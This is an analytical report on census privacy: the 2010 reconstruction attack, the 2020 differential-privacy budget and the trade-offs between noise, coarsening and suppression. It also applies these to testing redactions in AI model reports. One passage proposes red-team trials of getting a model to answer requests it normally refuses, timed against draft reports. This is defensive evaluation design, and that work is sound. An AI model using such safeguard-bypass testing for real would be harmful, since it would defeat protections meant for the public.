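| People and attacker's list | Inferences attempted | Attack correct | Most common guess correct | Proportional guess correct |
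|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial list | 166.1 million | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, census-quality list | 267.8 million | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed, commercial list | 587,000 | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed, census-quality list | 2.4 million | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The most exposed group was the 3.4 million people who lived in blocks with only one solution, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. Even with the census-quality list, the attack found a matching record for only 2.4 million of them, presumably because swapping had moved the others, and it was correct for 2.3 million. With the commercial list, it was correct for 560,000.

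The Bureau had earlier publicised a different number, 52 million. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) give the arithmetic behind it in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. For 45% of its rebuilt records, the Bureau found someone in the commercial files with the same block, age and sex, and it then confirmed 38% of these matches in the census. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 17% of the population. The comparable figure in Abowd and colleagues' results is the 68 million people whom the attack got right in the first row of the table. Both totals include everyone whom a guesser would also have got right. The 97 million figure isn't comparable with either, because it counts people whose records the staff rebuilt without needing to name them.

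### Would guessing have done as well?

When Ruggles and Van Riper were writing, the Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its rebuilt records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity, but not how many would match by chance. To estimate this, Ruggles and Van Riper filled 10,000 imaginary blocks with ages and sexes drawn at random from national figures. They then drew new combinations of age and sex and found a match on the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right in 77.8% of cases, so about 40.9% of invented records would match on everything.

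They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was higher in larger blocks. Real reconstruction should work best in small blocks, where there are fewer possibilities, while chance matches are more likely in blocks with more people.

Abowd and colleagues object to how this simulation counts matches. If a real block has one 40-year-old man, any number of invented 40-year-old men can match him, whereas the Bureau's method removes a record once it has been matched. The 40.9% is therefore probably too high. It also obscures a large difference between random guessing and the Bureau's method in blocks with fewer than ten people. In those blocks, random guessing got age and sex right in only 2.6% of cases, according to Ruggles and Van Riper, while the Bureau's records matched on all the characteristics just over 20% of the time.

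Francis (2022) made the same complaint with real data in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, using a version of the 2010 tables that the Bureau had protected with its new 2020 method. Francis used only people's addresses and guessed that each person belonged to the largest racial and ethnic group on their block. The guesses were right 75% of the time and covered 98% of people. The Bureau's attack on the original tables was right equally often, but it covered only 85% of people and also required their ages and sexes.

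Francis doesn't conclude that the new method failed. The Bureau publishes figures on race so people can learn what neighbourhoods are like, and it has said it doesn't mind if someone uses them to guess a resident's race. Francis argues that if such guesses are acceptable, the Bureau can't treat an attack that is no more accurate as proof of a breach.

For the population as a whole, the table above supports the critics. With the commercial list, the attack did worse than always guessing the most common group.

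Abowd and colleagues reply that the average conceals the people who need protection. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, someone who guesses "White" every time is right for 90% of the residents but always wrong for the Asian resident. If the Bureau had left that resident's record out, the tables would not show that anyone Asian lived there. An attacker who correctly infers this person's race can therefore only have done so because the person answered the census. Jarmin and colleagues favour this counterfactual comparison, which explains why the last two rows of the table look so different from the first two.

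A good measure of an attack's success should also fall when an agency strengthens its protections. Ruggles and Van Riper noted that when the Bureau swapped half of all households in a trial, the overall match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. They concluded, plausibly, that most of the matches had been luck. The newer measure fell more. For the most exposed people, the attack using the census-quality list was right 97.4% of the time after the Bureau swapped 5% of households and 77.9% after it swapped 50%. With the method the Bureau adopted for 2020, it was right 21.8% of the time, close to what proportional guessing achieves.

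### Does a match identify anyone?

Muralidhar and Ruggles object to the word "reidentification". They imagine a block with ten women aged 22 to 24, all White and not Hispanic. The attacker has ten names and ten identical rebuilt records, and pairs them at random. The Bureau then confirms a match if the census lists a person on the block with that name, age, sex, race and ethnicity. All ten pairs pass, whichever name goes with which record. But the names came from the attacker's own list, so the check is circular and confirms only that the ten women live there.

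The objection is partly right, because nobody can tell which record belongs to whom when several people share the same characteristics. Muralidhar and Ruggles calculate that only 17.4% of Americans can be singled out by sex and age group, which they treat as the most an attacker could reidentify this way. The Bureau counted possible matches for 97% using the census-quality list.

Keller and Abowd (2023), in *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*, give a much higher figure, with over 44% of people unique on their block by sex and age. Most of the gap probably arises because their figure uses exact ages and the lower one uses age groups. The lower figure seems more relevant to an attacker using the block tables, because those tables give only age groups for most adults.

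Neither figure undermines the result for the 3.4 million people, about 1% of the population. Abowd and colleagues counted only people who were unique on their block by sex and age group, so there were no neighbours who matched on both to confuse them with. The attack also correctly added their race and ethnicity, which were not on the attacker's list, so it revealed more than the attacker had supplied.

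### Which objections survive

The 52 million figure and its successors should no longer be used to measure harm. They count people whose details anyone could have guessed correctly along with people whom the tables exposed, and many of the supposed identifications were arbitrary. The critics were right about this, and the Bureau's staff now largely agree that the national totals are hard to interpret.

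Chance can't explain the result for minority residents, though. The attack was right 95% of the time, while the better guesser was right about 20% of the time, so the attack must have recovered information from those residents' own answers.

It is less clear how much this would help a real attacker. The 2.3 million correct inferences depend on having a list as good as the Bureau's own. The 95.4% for the commercial list also makes the attack look stronger than it is, because Abowd and colleagues calculated it only for people whom the companies had placed on the right block, and a real attacker couldn't tell who those people were. But the lists date from around 2010, and Abowd and colleagues note that better ones were available by 2020.

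An attacker would also have trouble checking the results. They could prove that a rebuilt record matched the swapped file, but they would need fieldwork or another source of correct answers to prove that the swapped file matched what the person had told the census. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this problem with a method that ranks rebuilt records by how likely they are to appear in the real data, so an attacker would know which ones to check first.

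An attacker doesn't need to rebuild everything to expose someone. In the seven-person block that Garfinkel and colleagues invented, withholding all the figures for females and for males leaves eight possible solutions, but all eight contain the same four people, so those four are still exposed. Keller and Abowd accuse some critics of setting an all-or-nothing standard, under which an attack counts only if it recovers the whole database.

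The critics' remaining objections are about how much harm an attack could do. Ruggles and Van Riper observe that race, age and sex are not very sensitive, and that an intruder could often find them more easily in voter or property records. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, adds that nobody outside the Bureau is known to have revealed an identified person's answers from decennial census data. Abowd and colleagues respond that race was only an example, and that people would care more about exposure of a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than the lease allows. But they didn't rebuild any of these facts, so this part of the Bureau's case is a conjecture until someone tries. Muralidhar and Ruggles doubt that the tables would allow such a reconstruction, since the Bureau doesn't cross-tabulate family relationships with age, sex and race in the same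 detail.

Keller and Abowd think it would be irresponsible to wait for a known attack before acting. A company that discovers a hole in its firewall doesn't leave it open until a hacker comes through. The National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2024) also describes the risk of reconstruction as more than hypothetical. But fixing a firewall has almost no effect on honest users, while adding noise to the census makes the data they use less accurate. The experiment showed that the 2010 tables exposed some people's answers, which is a reason to protect them better, but it can't show how much accuracy to give up for that protection.

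The timing did not help the Bureau's case. It announced its choice of differential privacy in September 2017 but, according to Muralidhar and Ruggles, began reporting results from the experiment only in 2018. It published a detailed description in 2021, during a lawsuit and after it had finished collecting responses to the 2020 census. The early results also lacked the comparison with guessing, which is the Bureau's strongest evidence. Jarmin and colleagues argue that anyone proposing a measure of disclosure risk should judge it by objective criteria fixed in advance. The Bureau's experiment would have been more convincing if it had followed that rule.

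### Attacking a draft model report

An AI developer could test a draft report in a similar way. It would give a skilled team the draft and everything already public, and ask the team to find out what the report was meant to conceal. A second team would get the same task and public sources, but not the draft. If the first team does much better, the draft reveals something it was meant to conceal.

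It is unclear whether any developer or evaluator has done this. The SecureBio, Irregular and Anthropic exercises described earlier tested models, not what readers can extract from a report about a model.

The second team corresponds to the census guessers. Without it, a developer might cut a useful passage because the first team worked out a secret that any competent biologist would have guessed, or might dismiss a real leak by assuming the team could have found the secret anyway. To isolate the effect of one disputed passage, the developer could give a third team a draft without it, which would be closer to the leave-one-out comparison in the census experiment.

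When a developer tests redactions, it knows the right answers, which it doesn't when it tries to judge hazards in general. Suppose a draft describes a model's help with several laboratory tasks without naming them. The teams can try to name the tasks, and a referee can check their answers against the unredacted draft, much as the Bureau checked its inferences against the original census file. Both teams need the same description of the assignment, because a team asked "which virus was it?" learns from the question that it was a virus.

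Passages about safeguards need a practical test. The teams could try to get the model to answer requests it normally refuses, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones. The time each team takes may matter more than how often it succeeds. If the draft cuts the search for a working prompt from three days to an hour, it has helped an attacker, even if both teams eventually succeed.

Some of the choices that caused trouble in the census dispute are easy to settle beforehand:

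- **What counts as success.** The developer should write down which facts the teams must not recover, how close an answer has to be, and how large a difference between the teams it will accept.
- **Which results to report separately.** A draft might protect 19 redactions out of 20 and reveal the most dangerous one. An overall score of 95% would hide that, just as national averages hid the minority residents of a block.
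- **What the attackers may use.** In a brief on a Census Bureau household survey, the National Academies advised the Bureau to consider the full range of options open to intruders, including other databases and changes over time. For a model report, that means earlier reports, outside evaluators' findings, the model itself and whatever users have posted about it.

A fixed limit can still give an unreliable result when the test is small. *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data* refers to an attack on hospital discharge records from Washington in which the attackers correctly matched 8 of 81 people, a rate of 0.099, just over the accepted limit of 0.09. With seven matches, the same data would have passed. A draft model report may contain only a dozen secrets worth testing, so one lucky guess could change the result. Randomly assigning several people to each group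 and having them work separately would help keep the developer from mistaking a difference in skill for a leak. For the few secrets that could help someone cause mass casualties, a rate makes little sense, and a developer might reasonably decide that a single recovery is enough to change the draft.

Passing such a test would be weak evidence that a release is safe, because real attackers may be more skilled or patient than the test team and can wait for better tools. The 2010 census tables met the Bureau's own standards when it published them. Failing is more informative, because it shows the developer a particular leak that it can fix.

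The developer would also have to decide how much to say about the test. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider would normally need an independent way to learn how accurate the attack was, and that the Bureau supplied this information when it published its results. An attacker who reads them knows to trust inferences about the most exposed people and to ignore many other inferences. By the time it published the results, the Bureau could no longer withdraw the 2010 tables. A developer testing a draft can correct it first, then publish the test's design and the result for the corrected version, without listing what the first team found.

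## Setting how much protection to apply: the 2020 census privacy budget

An attack like the one on the 2010 tables can show that a release exposes people, but someone still has to decide how much protection is enough. When the Census Bureau relied on swapping, it made that decision in private. Differential privacy required it to choose a number, *epsilon*, which it published. Between 2019 and 2021 the Bureau raised epsilon for people's records from 4 to 17.14. Critics have argued ever since that this setting adds too much noise for the data's users, gives too little protection to the people in the data, or both.

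### One count with noise added

Suppose an agency holds a database, x. Now imagine a second database, x′, that is identical except that one person's record is different. The agency applies a randomised procedure, M, to its data and publishes the result. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, give the standard definition. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set of possible results, E,

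P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ E]

Here P means probability, e is the constant equal to about 2.718, and ε is epsilon. No result can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's real record as with a different one. If ε is 0, e^ε is 1, so the person's answers don't change the probability of any result, and nobody can learn anything from the results. If ε is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by up to a factor of about 1.1.

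Take a block with one Asian resident. The agency wants to publish the number of Asian residents, so it adds a random whole number, k, to the true count. It chooses k so that larger errors are less likely, with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). The Bureau used this kind of noise, called geometric noise, in its early tests. With ε at 1, the most likely published counts are:

| Published count | Probability if the true count is 1 | Probability if that resident had given another race |
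|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.3% | 17.0% |
| 0 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 1 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 2.3% |

In every row, the two probabilities differ by a factor of e^1, or about 2.7. A reader who sees a 1 therefore has some evidence that an Asian person lives on the block, but a true count of 0 could easily have produced that 1.

The published count is off by a little less than one person on average. With ε at 0.1, it would be off by about 10, an error that would make the count useless for this block but would hardly matter for a large city.

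### What an attacker can infer

The definition also limits how much an attacker can learn about one person. Suppose the attacker knows everyone else's answers and thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the remaining resident is Asian. Seeing the published count can multiply those odds by at most e^ε.

The 1% suspicion can rise to at most 1.1% when ε is 0.1, 2.7% when ε is 1, and 99.9996% when ε is 17, which is no useful limit.

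These are ceilings, and an actual attacker may learn much less. A ceiling of 99.9996% means only that the mathematics can't by itself rule out someone identifying the resident's race.

### Why losses add up

Suppose the agency publishes the same count twice, with fresh noise each time. Each release can multiply the attacker's odds by up to e^ε. Multiplying two powers of e adds their exponents, so releases with epsilons of ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined epsilon of ε₁ + ε₂. If each release has an epsilon of 1, the attacker's 1% suspicion can rise to at most 2.7% after one release, 6.9% after two, and 99.6% after ten. Repeated releases weaken the protection because averaging many noisy versions of a count cancels out most of the noise.

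This is why statisticians speak of a privacy-loss budget. The agency sets a total, and every table made from the confidential data uses up part of it. Counting the same person in a block table and again in a county table draws on the budget twice. Counts for two different blocks can each use the full amount, because each person lives in only one block. Rearranging or adding up figures that already contain noise uses none of the budget.

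Older methods have no such rule. As Abowd and colleagues point out, an attacker who learns one withheld figure from another source may be able to work out many others by subtraction, and the agency cannot calculate in advance how many figures would be exposed. With differential privacy, protection still weakens as an agency publishes more, but by a known amount.

### The version the Bureau used

In its first tests, the Bureau used geometric noise and the strict definition above, often called pure differential privacy. In 2020 it switched to noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. This noise produces fewer very large errors, which appealed to the Bureau because it didn't want to publish wildly inaccurate figures for a few towns.

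Bell-curve noise can't satisfy the strict definition, however. Far out in the tails of the curve, the ratio between the two probabilities keeps growing, so no single epsilon covers every possible result. The Bureau therefore used a variant called *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, which has its own parameter, *rho* (ρ):

D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ ρα, for every α greater than 1

D_α, the Rényi divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A higher α gives more weight to the most revealing results. The rule allows the system to produce very revealing results, as long as they are rare enough. Rho adds up across releases, as epsilon does in the strict version.

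Few people outside the field had heard of rho, so the Bureau translated it back into epsilon. This also requires a number called *delta* (δ), which the Bureau set at one in ten billion. Abowd and colleagues interpret delta as an upper limit on the probability that the stated epsilon fails to hold. Each rho corresponds to a range of epsilon and delta pairs, and they warn that any one pair gives a very incomplete picture.

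### From the nation down to the block

Abowd and colleagues explain why adding noise to every block and then summing the blocks is a poor way to protect a census. Suppose the noise in each block has a variance of 1, so that a typical error is about one person. The 2020 census had 5,892,698 blocks where people might live, so the national total would typically be off by about 2,400. If the agency instead split the same privacy budget equally among six levels (the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks), counts at every level would typically be off by about 2.4 people. A tract is part of a county, and a block group is part of a tract. Splitting the budget this way would make block counts somewhat less accurate and nearly all other counts much more accurate.

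The Bureau built its system, TopDown, on this idea. For the redistricting file, the first detailed release of 2020 data, the system worked as follows:

1. The Bureau fixed some figures at their exact values. These were the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied "group quarters" in each block, such as prisons and college dormitories.
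2. It divided the budget among the six levels, then among the tables at each level.
3. Software added random noise to every table at every level.
4. Starting with the nation, the software looked for whole numbers, none of them negative, that came as close as possible to the noisy ones. It then did the same for the states, forcing them to add up to the national figures, and continued down to the blocks.
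5. The software wrote out an artificial record for each person and housing unit, and the Bureau made its tables from those records.

Publishing an exact figure mathematically requires an infinite privacy budget, so the Bureau did not count the fixed figures in step 1 toward its budget.

Dividing the budget was as much a policy decision as choosing the total. The table shows how the Bureau divided the budget for people's records in its last test and in the final version.

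| Level | Share in April 2021 test | Share in final version |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| States | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| Counties | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Tracts | 5.0% | 16.8% |
| Block groups | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Blocks | 50.7% | 4.0% |

These shares can be used to calculate the noise in a figure. In the final version, the total rho for people's records was 2.56. Counties received 10.9% of it, and 76.3% of the counties' share went to their total populations. The variance of the noise is 1 divided by the product of these three numbers, or about 4.7, which gives an average error of 1.7 people. When the Bureau ran the system on 2010 data, the average error in a county's total population was 1.75.

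### How removing negative numbers creates bias

The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it. Most of the system's bias comes from step 4. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), a handbook for data users, gives the example of an imaginary block with one child and nine adults. The noise changes these counts to −1 children, 10 adults and a total of 11 people. In step 4, the software has to remove the negative count and make the numbers add up.

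Suppose a block has no residents of a certain kind. Noise of +2 and noise of −2 are equally likely, but the software can't leave a count at −2. If it changes every negative count to zero and keeps the positive ones, the average ends up above zero. This could happen many times, because the system sorted each block's residents into 2,016 combinations of race, ethnicity, age group and type of residence, and nearly all of them were empty. The software had already set the total for the surrounding block group, so any people it added to small blocks had to come out of larger ones.

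The pattern is clear in the results that Abowd and colleagues report from a run on 2010 data:

| True population of block | Median error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 2.7 |
| 1 to 9 | +1 | 3.3 |
| 10 to 99 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 100 to 999 | −5 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 or more | −26 | 27.1 |

The Bureau could have avoided this bias by publishing the noisy figures unaltered, including negative counts, but its software for making tables needs a file with one record per person, and readers would find a population of −1.3 strange. It reduced the bias by determining total populations before the details.

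### How epsilon rose

A committee of the Census Bureau's senior career executives set the budget. The Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) states that the goal was the lowest epsilon that would support users' legitimate needs. To find out what those needs were, the Bureau ran its new system on the 2010 census and published the results as "demonstration data", so users could compare them with the figures they already had.

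| Release | People | Housing | Simple sum | Combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| September and November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.36 |
| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 11.14 |
| Final redistricting settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 17.44 |

The last two columns differ because, after the switch to bell-curve noise, the correct method was to add the rhos and then convert the total to epsilon. The Bureau publicised the simple sums so that people could compare them with earlier releases. This has caused a lot of confusion. The Bureau added to it by giving 4.0 and 0.5 for all four earlier datasets in its April 2021 newsletter, although the 2019 memorandum had allotted 2 to housing.

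Muralidhar and Ruggles describe the public reaction to the first demonstration data as quite negative because of the data's poor accuracy. The Census Bureau spent 2020 improving the algorithm while holding epsilon roughly steady, then began looking for a privacy budget that would satisfy users. The Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) refers to more than 600 experimental runs.

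The main target came from voting-rights law. In places with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of its true value at least 95% of the time. Staff searched one geographic level at a time for the smallest budget that met this target, which led to the April 2021 settings. They used 2010 data because fitting the system to the 2020 answers would have leaked information about those answers.

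Users submitted 48 detailed comments on the April data. According to the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*, they complained that figures for tribal areas had become less accurate, and they wanted better data on race, small towns and vacant housing. The committee met for a total of four and a half hours between June 3 and June 8, 2021, and raised epsilon again. With the final settings, the data met the voting-rights target even for places with 200 to 249 people.

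The Bureau decided how useful the data had to be and then looked for the lowest risk that would allow it. Duncan and colleagues recommend the reverse, starting from a limit on risk. Without a ceiling on epsilon, each reasonable request for accuracy pushed it up. Those asking for accuracy could show the committee specific errors, such as a tribal government's bad population figure, while nobody could identify a person whom an extra point of epsilon would expose.

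However, people's exact locations got better protection even though the total budget more than doubled between April and the final version. The Census Bureau cut the blocks' share so sharply that the rho allocated to them fell from 0.53 to 0.10. The Bureau's handbook lists a separate epsilon of 3.06 for which block someone lives in, given their block group. With that epsilon, a 1% suspicion can rise to at most about 18%. For race, the handbook lists an epsilon of 10.08, which allows a 1% suspicion to rise to as much as 99.6%.

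The budget covered only the redistricting file. In October 2022 the committee approved settings for a much larger file on age, households and housing, with more than 7.5 billion statistics. In its announcement, the Census Bureau described which tables would receive more of the budget but did not give a new total.

### What the noise did to the figures

The best-known criticism came from political scientists and statisticians. In *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the published 2010 figures with the April 2021 demonstration data and simulated district maps with both. They found that the new system tended to undercount people in racially or politically mixed precincts, and concluded that maps drawn with the noisy data would probably break the rule that districts must have equal populations, as courts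 then interpreted it.

*Census TopDown* (2022), a study of redistricting that relied mainly on reconstructed 2010 data from Texas, is more reassuring. It reports that mapmakers could still draw districts with acceptably equal populations and detect racially polarised voting. The findings differ partly because the standards differ. An error of a few dozen people doesn't matter much if districts only need to be roughly the right size, but it does if the law demands near-exact equality.

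The Bureau changed the system in response to complaints about the April data. Its figures for the final version show the same kind of bias that Kenny and colleagues found, but the bias is small. When Abowd and colleagues divided areas into fifths by racial diversity, the least diverse fifth of block groups gained 1.7 people on average and the most diverse fifth lost 2.9. In counties, the average gain or loss was less than 0.2 people. Abowd and colleagues also report that districts where a minority group made up about half the population were as likely to move above 50% as below it.

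In a second study, *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2024), Kenny and colleagues compared the final system with swapping. They used two runs of the new system on 2010 data and the noisy counts from before step 4. Those counts were too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The corrections in step 4 removed much of the noise, and the resulting figures were about as accurate as swapped ones. Both methods' errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people. Muralidhar and Ruggles cite both studies as evidence that the data on minorities are inaccurate, but the second is much more favorable to the new system than the first.

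Noise in census counts is a particular problem for health researchers, because they divide deaths or illnesses by a census population. If a neighbourhood has 50 elderly Hispanic residents and two die, the death rate is 4%. If noise reduces the 50 to 42, the same two deaths give a rate of 4.8%. Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020), in *How Differential Privacy Will Affect Our Understanding of Health Disparities in the United States*, recalculated death rates with the first demonstration data. The rates changed more for Black and Hispanic people than for White people, and more in rural areas than in cities.

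That study tested a version of the system with a much lower epsilon and a cruder algorithm, so its results don't measure the error in the final data. The problem remains for small groups, though, because noise of a given size matters more in a smaller population. In the Bureau's run on 2010 data, on average, a county's total was off by fewer than two people, but the errors in its counts by race and Hispanic origin added up to 165 people across 126 categories.

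Some of the published results are also absurd. Muralidhar and Ruggles list blocks that have residents but are completely under water, blocks with children but no adults, and blocks with households but no people. Many of these contradictions arise because the Bureau added noise to its files on people and housing separately. Its handbook advises users to combine blocks into larger areas and not to divide a small area's population by its number of households. This advice is sensible, but it means the Bureau published millions of block figures that it doesn't want anyone to use individually.

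The Bureau's main reply is that the census was never exact. People make mistakes on their forms, and census takers miss some residents and count others twice. Abowd and colleagues compare the average error from the privacy system with two simulations of ordinary error in the 2010 census. The first estimates how much the count would vary if the Bureau repeated the census, and the second estimates how far the count was from the true population.

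| Average error in total population | Privacy system | Repeating the census | Distance from true population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 4.8 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| County | 1.75 | 117 | 964 |

The reply is convincing for counties, where the privacy system adds fewer than two people to an error that may already be close to a thousand. It is weaker for blocks, where the new error is about as large as the old one and three times as large as the variation between repeated censuses. The comparison also covers only total populations, while many of the complaints were about race and age. The privacy system was also the only source of error that the Bureau could have reduced simply by choosing a larger privacy budget.

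The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supports the aim of stronger protection but criticizes how the Bureau carried it out. The new system substantially delayed the data, led the Bureau to publish far less of it, and reduced the quality of some of it. The delays and cutbacks get less attention than the noise, even though researchers can often allow for noise but can't use tables the Bureau never publishes.

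### Does an epsilon of 17 protect anyone?

Other critics think the Bureau added too little noise. Ruggles told News Center Maine that the inventors of differential privacy "regard such a high epsilon as pointless". Muralidhar and Ruggles quote two of those inventors, Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry. Dwork had suggested epsilon values such as 0.01, 0.1 or, in some cases, about 0.7 or 1.1. McSherry called Apple's use of an epsilon of 14 per day "relatively pointless". Muralidhar and Ruggles conclude that the 2020 data offer neither privacy nor accuracy.

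They support this by calculating e^ε for large values of epsilon and mistakenly presenting the enormous results as the odds that disclosure will occur. The number e^ε is the most by which a release can multiply an attacker's odds, and it doesn't measure how often anyone will reach that limit. A limit of 28 million, for example, would be useless as a guarantee of protection, but it wouldn't show that any attacker's odds had actually risen that much.

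The actual protection is probably stronger than the stated epsilon indicates. The limit has to hold even against an attacker who knows every other person's answers and makes perfect use of all the published figures. The Bureau also chose a cautious formula for converting rho into epsilon and delta. *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think* (Su, Su and Wang, 2024) tracks the privacy losses more precisely and finds that the Bureau left between 8.5% and 13.8% of its budget unused at each geographic level. It calculates that the Bureau could have reduced the variance of its noise by 15% to 25% while keeping the same privacy guarantee.

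This finding matters more for accuracy than for privacy. Reducing an epsilon of 17 by 14% leaves nearly 15, which is no more reassuring. The reconstruction experiment provides better evidence of protection. Against data protected with the 2020 method, the attack by Abowd and colleagues did little better than proportional guessing, even for the most exposed people. But a stronger attack might do better, and the stated epsilon does not account for the exact figures that the Bureau published alongside the noisy ones.

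The Bureau adopted differential privacy largely because it offers a guarantee against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. At an epsilon of 17, that guarantee is too weak to reassure anyone that an individual's race will stay private. The Bureau still has a well-documented way of adding noise that has withstood one serious attack. That is useful, but the evidence for it is more like what agencies had for their older methods than the Bureau's publicity suggested.

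### Stating a tolerance for an AI report

Publishing the privacy budget was useful, even though the number was hard to interpret. Ruggles could object that it was too high, and Su and colleagues could show that the Bureau had added more noise than it needed. Outsiders could not make similar criticisms of the 2010 swapping rate because it was secret. In 2025 the Bureau chose the same general approach for block populations in the 2030 census, but a government order later prohibited noise infusion.

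AI developers have no equivalent of epsilon for the hazards in a model report, because they can't calculate how much a passage changes an attacker's chances of success. If a developer announced a "hazard budget" of 3, outsiders couldn't check or dispute the number.

A developer could use the draft-attack test suggested earlier to limit how much a draft may help an attacker. For example, it might decide that a draft must not cut the time trained biologists need to identify a redacted technique by more than 10%. Outsiders could then argue that 10% is too much, or that the biologists weren't skilled enough to represent a real attacker. This limit covers only one kind of help, so the developer would need a separate limit for passages about safeguards.

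The developer should also set its limit before asking readers what they want to see. Health officials, academics and outside testers will all have good reasons for wanting more detail, and the Bureau's experience suggests that a limit set afterwards will be raised to fit the requests. The developer could choose the limit using the report on its previous model. It wouldn't yet know which of the new model's results would be embarrassing, so it would be harder to choose a limit that excluded them.

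The rule for adding up privacy losses doesn't apply to hazards. Two passages that are harmless separately might be hazardous together, for example if one reveals which organism the testers used and the other reveals which technique. A developer that tests passages separately therefore also has to test the whole draft.

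## Choosing between noise, coarser figures and withheld figures

An agency that has set a limit on risk can stay within it by adding noise, publishing coarser figures or withholding some figures. Each method hurts different users and leaves different facts exposed. The Census Bureau could use any of them until June 4, 2026, when its parent department, the Department of Commerce, banned it from using noise.

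### What each method costs

| Method | What honest users lose | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Detail, especially about small places and groups | Combine overlapping groups to work out the parts |
| Suppression | The sensitive figures, plus safe ones that would give them away | Subtract, if the agency has missed a link between tables |
| Swapping | Accuracy in local figures, by an amount the agency usually keeps secret | Learn about households that the agency didn't swap |
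| Noise infusion | Some accuracy in nearly every figure, which matters most for small counts | Average out the noise, if the agency publishes too many figures |
| Synthetic data | Any pattern that the statistical model leaves out | Learn about real people whose records the model copies too closely |

Coarse figures are often no more accurate than noisy ones, even though they look it. If all final digits are equally common, rounding to the nearest 5 puts a count off by 1.2 people on average, while geometric noise with epsilon at 1 puts it off by about 0.9. But rounding never puts a count off by more than 2, whereas about 7% of the noisy counts would be off by 3 or more.

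Rounding errors can also add up. Suppose a mapmaker combines 100 blocks, each with one Asian resident, into a new voting district. Under the Bureau's rule that turns every count from 1 to 7 into a 4, the district would appear to have 400 Asian residents. Noisy counts with epsilon set to 1 would add up to roughly 100, with a typical error of about 14, if the agency left negative counts unchanged.

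### How safe-looking totals can expose four firms

Coarsening can also fail to protect anyone. Dwork's post *An American privacy emergency* shows this with an example about breweries. Six other researchers signed the post, including John Abowd, who co-authored the Bureau's reconstruction experiment.

The example builds on one by Nathan Goldschlag, inspired by the Bureau's statistics on local businesses. If a county has only one brewery, publishing the number of brewery workers reveals how many that firm employs. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own workers from the total and learn how many the competitor employs. If it has more than two and the agency withholds the figure to be safe, someone thinking of opening a brewery there knows less about the market.

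Dwork adds a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose they employ these numbers of people:

| | Brewing | Bottling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| South Bend | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| County | 20 | 8 | 28 |

Each of the four inner figures describes a single firm, so the agency withholds them and publishes the totals for each town and each industry. It also publishes a total of 15 for the county's publicly owned companies, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler.

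An attacker can add the brewing total to the public-company total to get 35. This sum counts the North Bend brewery twice and both South Bend firms once. Subtracting South Bend's 11 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 workers. The North Bend bottler then has 17 − 12 = 5, the South Bend brewery 20 − 12 = 8, and the South Bend bottler 15 − 12 = 3. The agency has revealed the size of all four workforces, even though every figure it published combined at least two firms.

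Noise would make this calculation unreliable. If random errors changed the 17, 11, 20 and 15 to 18, 9, 21 and 14, the same algebra would give 13, 5, 8 and 1, and the attacker couldn't tell which two of those answers were right.

Rounding, a form of coarsening, would help here, so Dwork's conclusion that elementary calculations destroy confidentiality without noise is too strong. If the agency rounded the two town totals, the two industry totals and the public-company total to the nearest 5, an attacker could work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 10 and 13 workers. That might still be close enough to interest a competitor, and more tables could narrow the range.

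### Why hiding one figure means hiding others

The same table shows why suppression spreads. Suppose only the South Bend bottler's 3 is sensitive. If the agency withholds just that figure, a reader can recover it from its row (11 − 8) or its column (8 − 5), so the agency also has to withhold the 8 in its row and the 5 in its column. But a reader can work out both of those from the 12, because 17 − 12 = 5 and 20 − 12 = 8, so the agency has to withhold all four figures to protect one.

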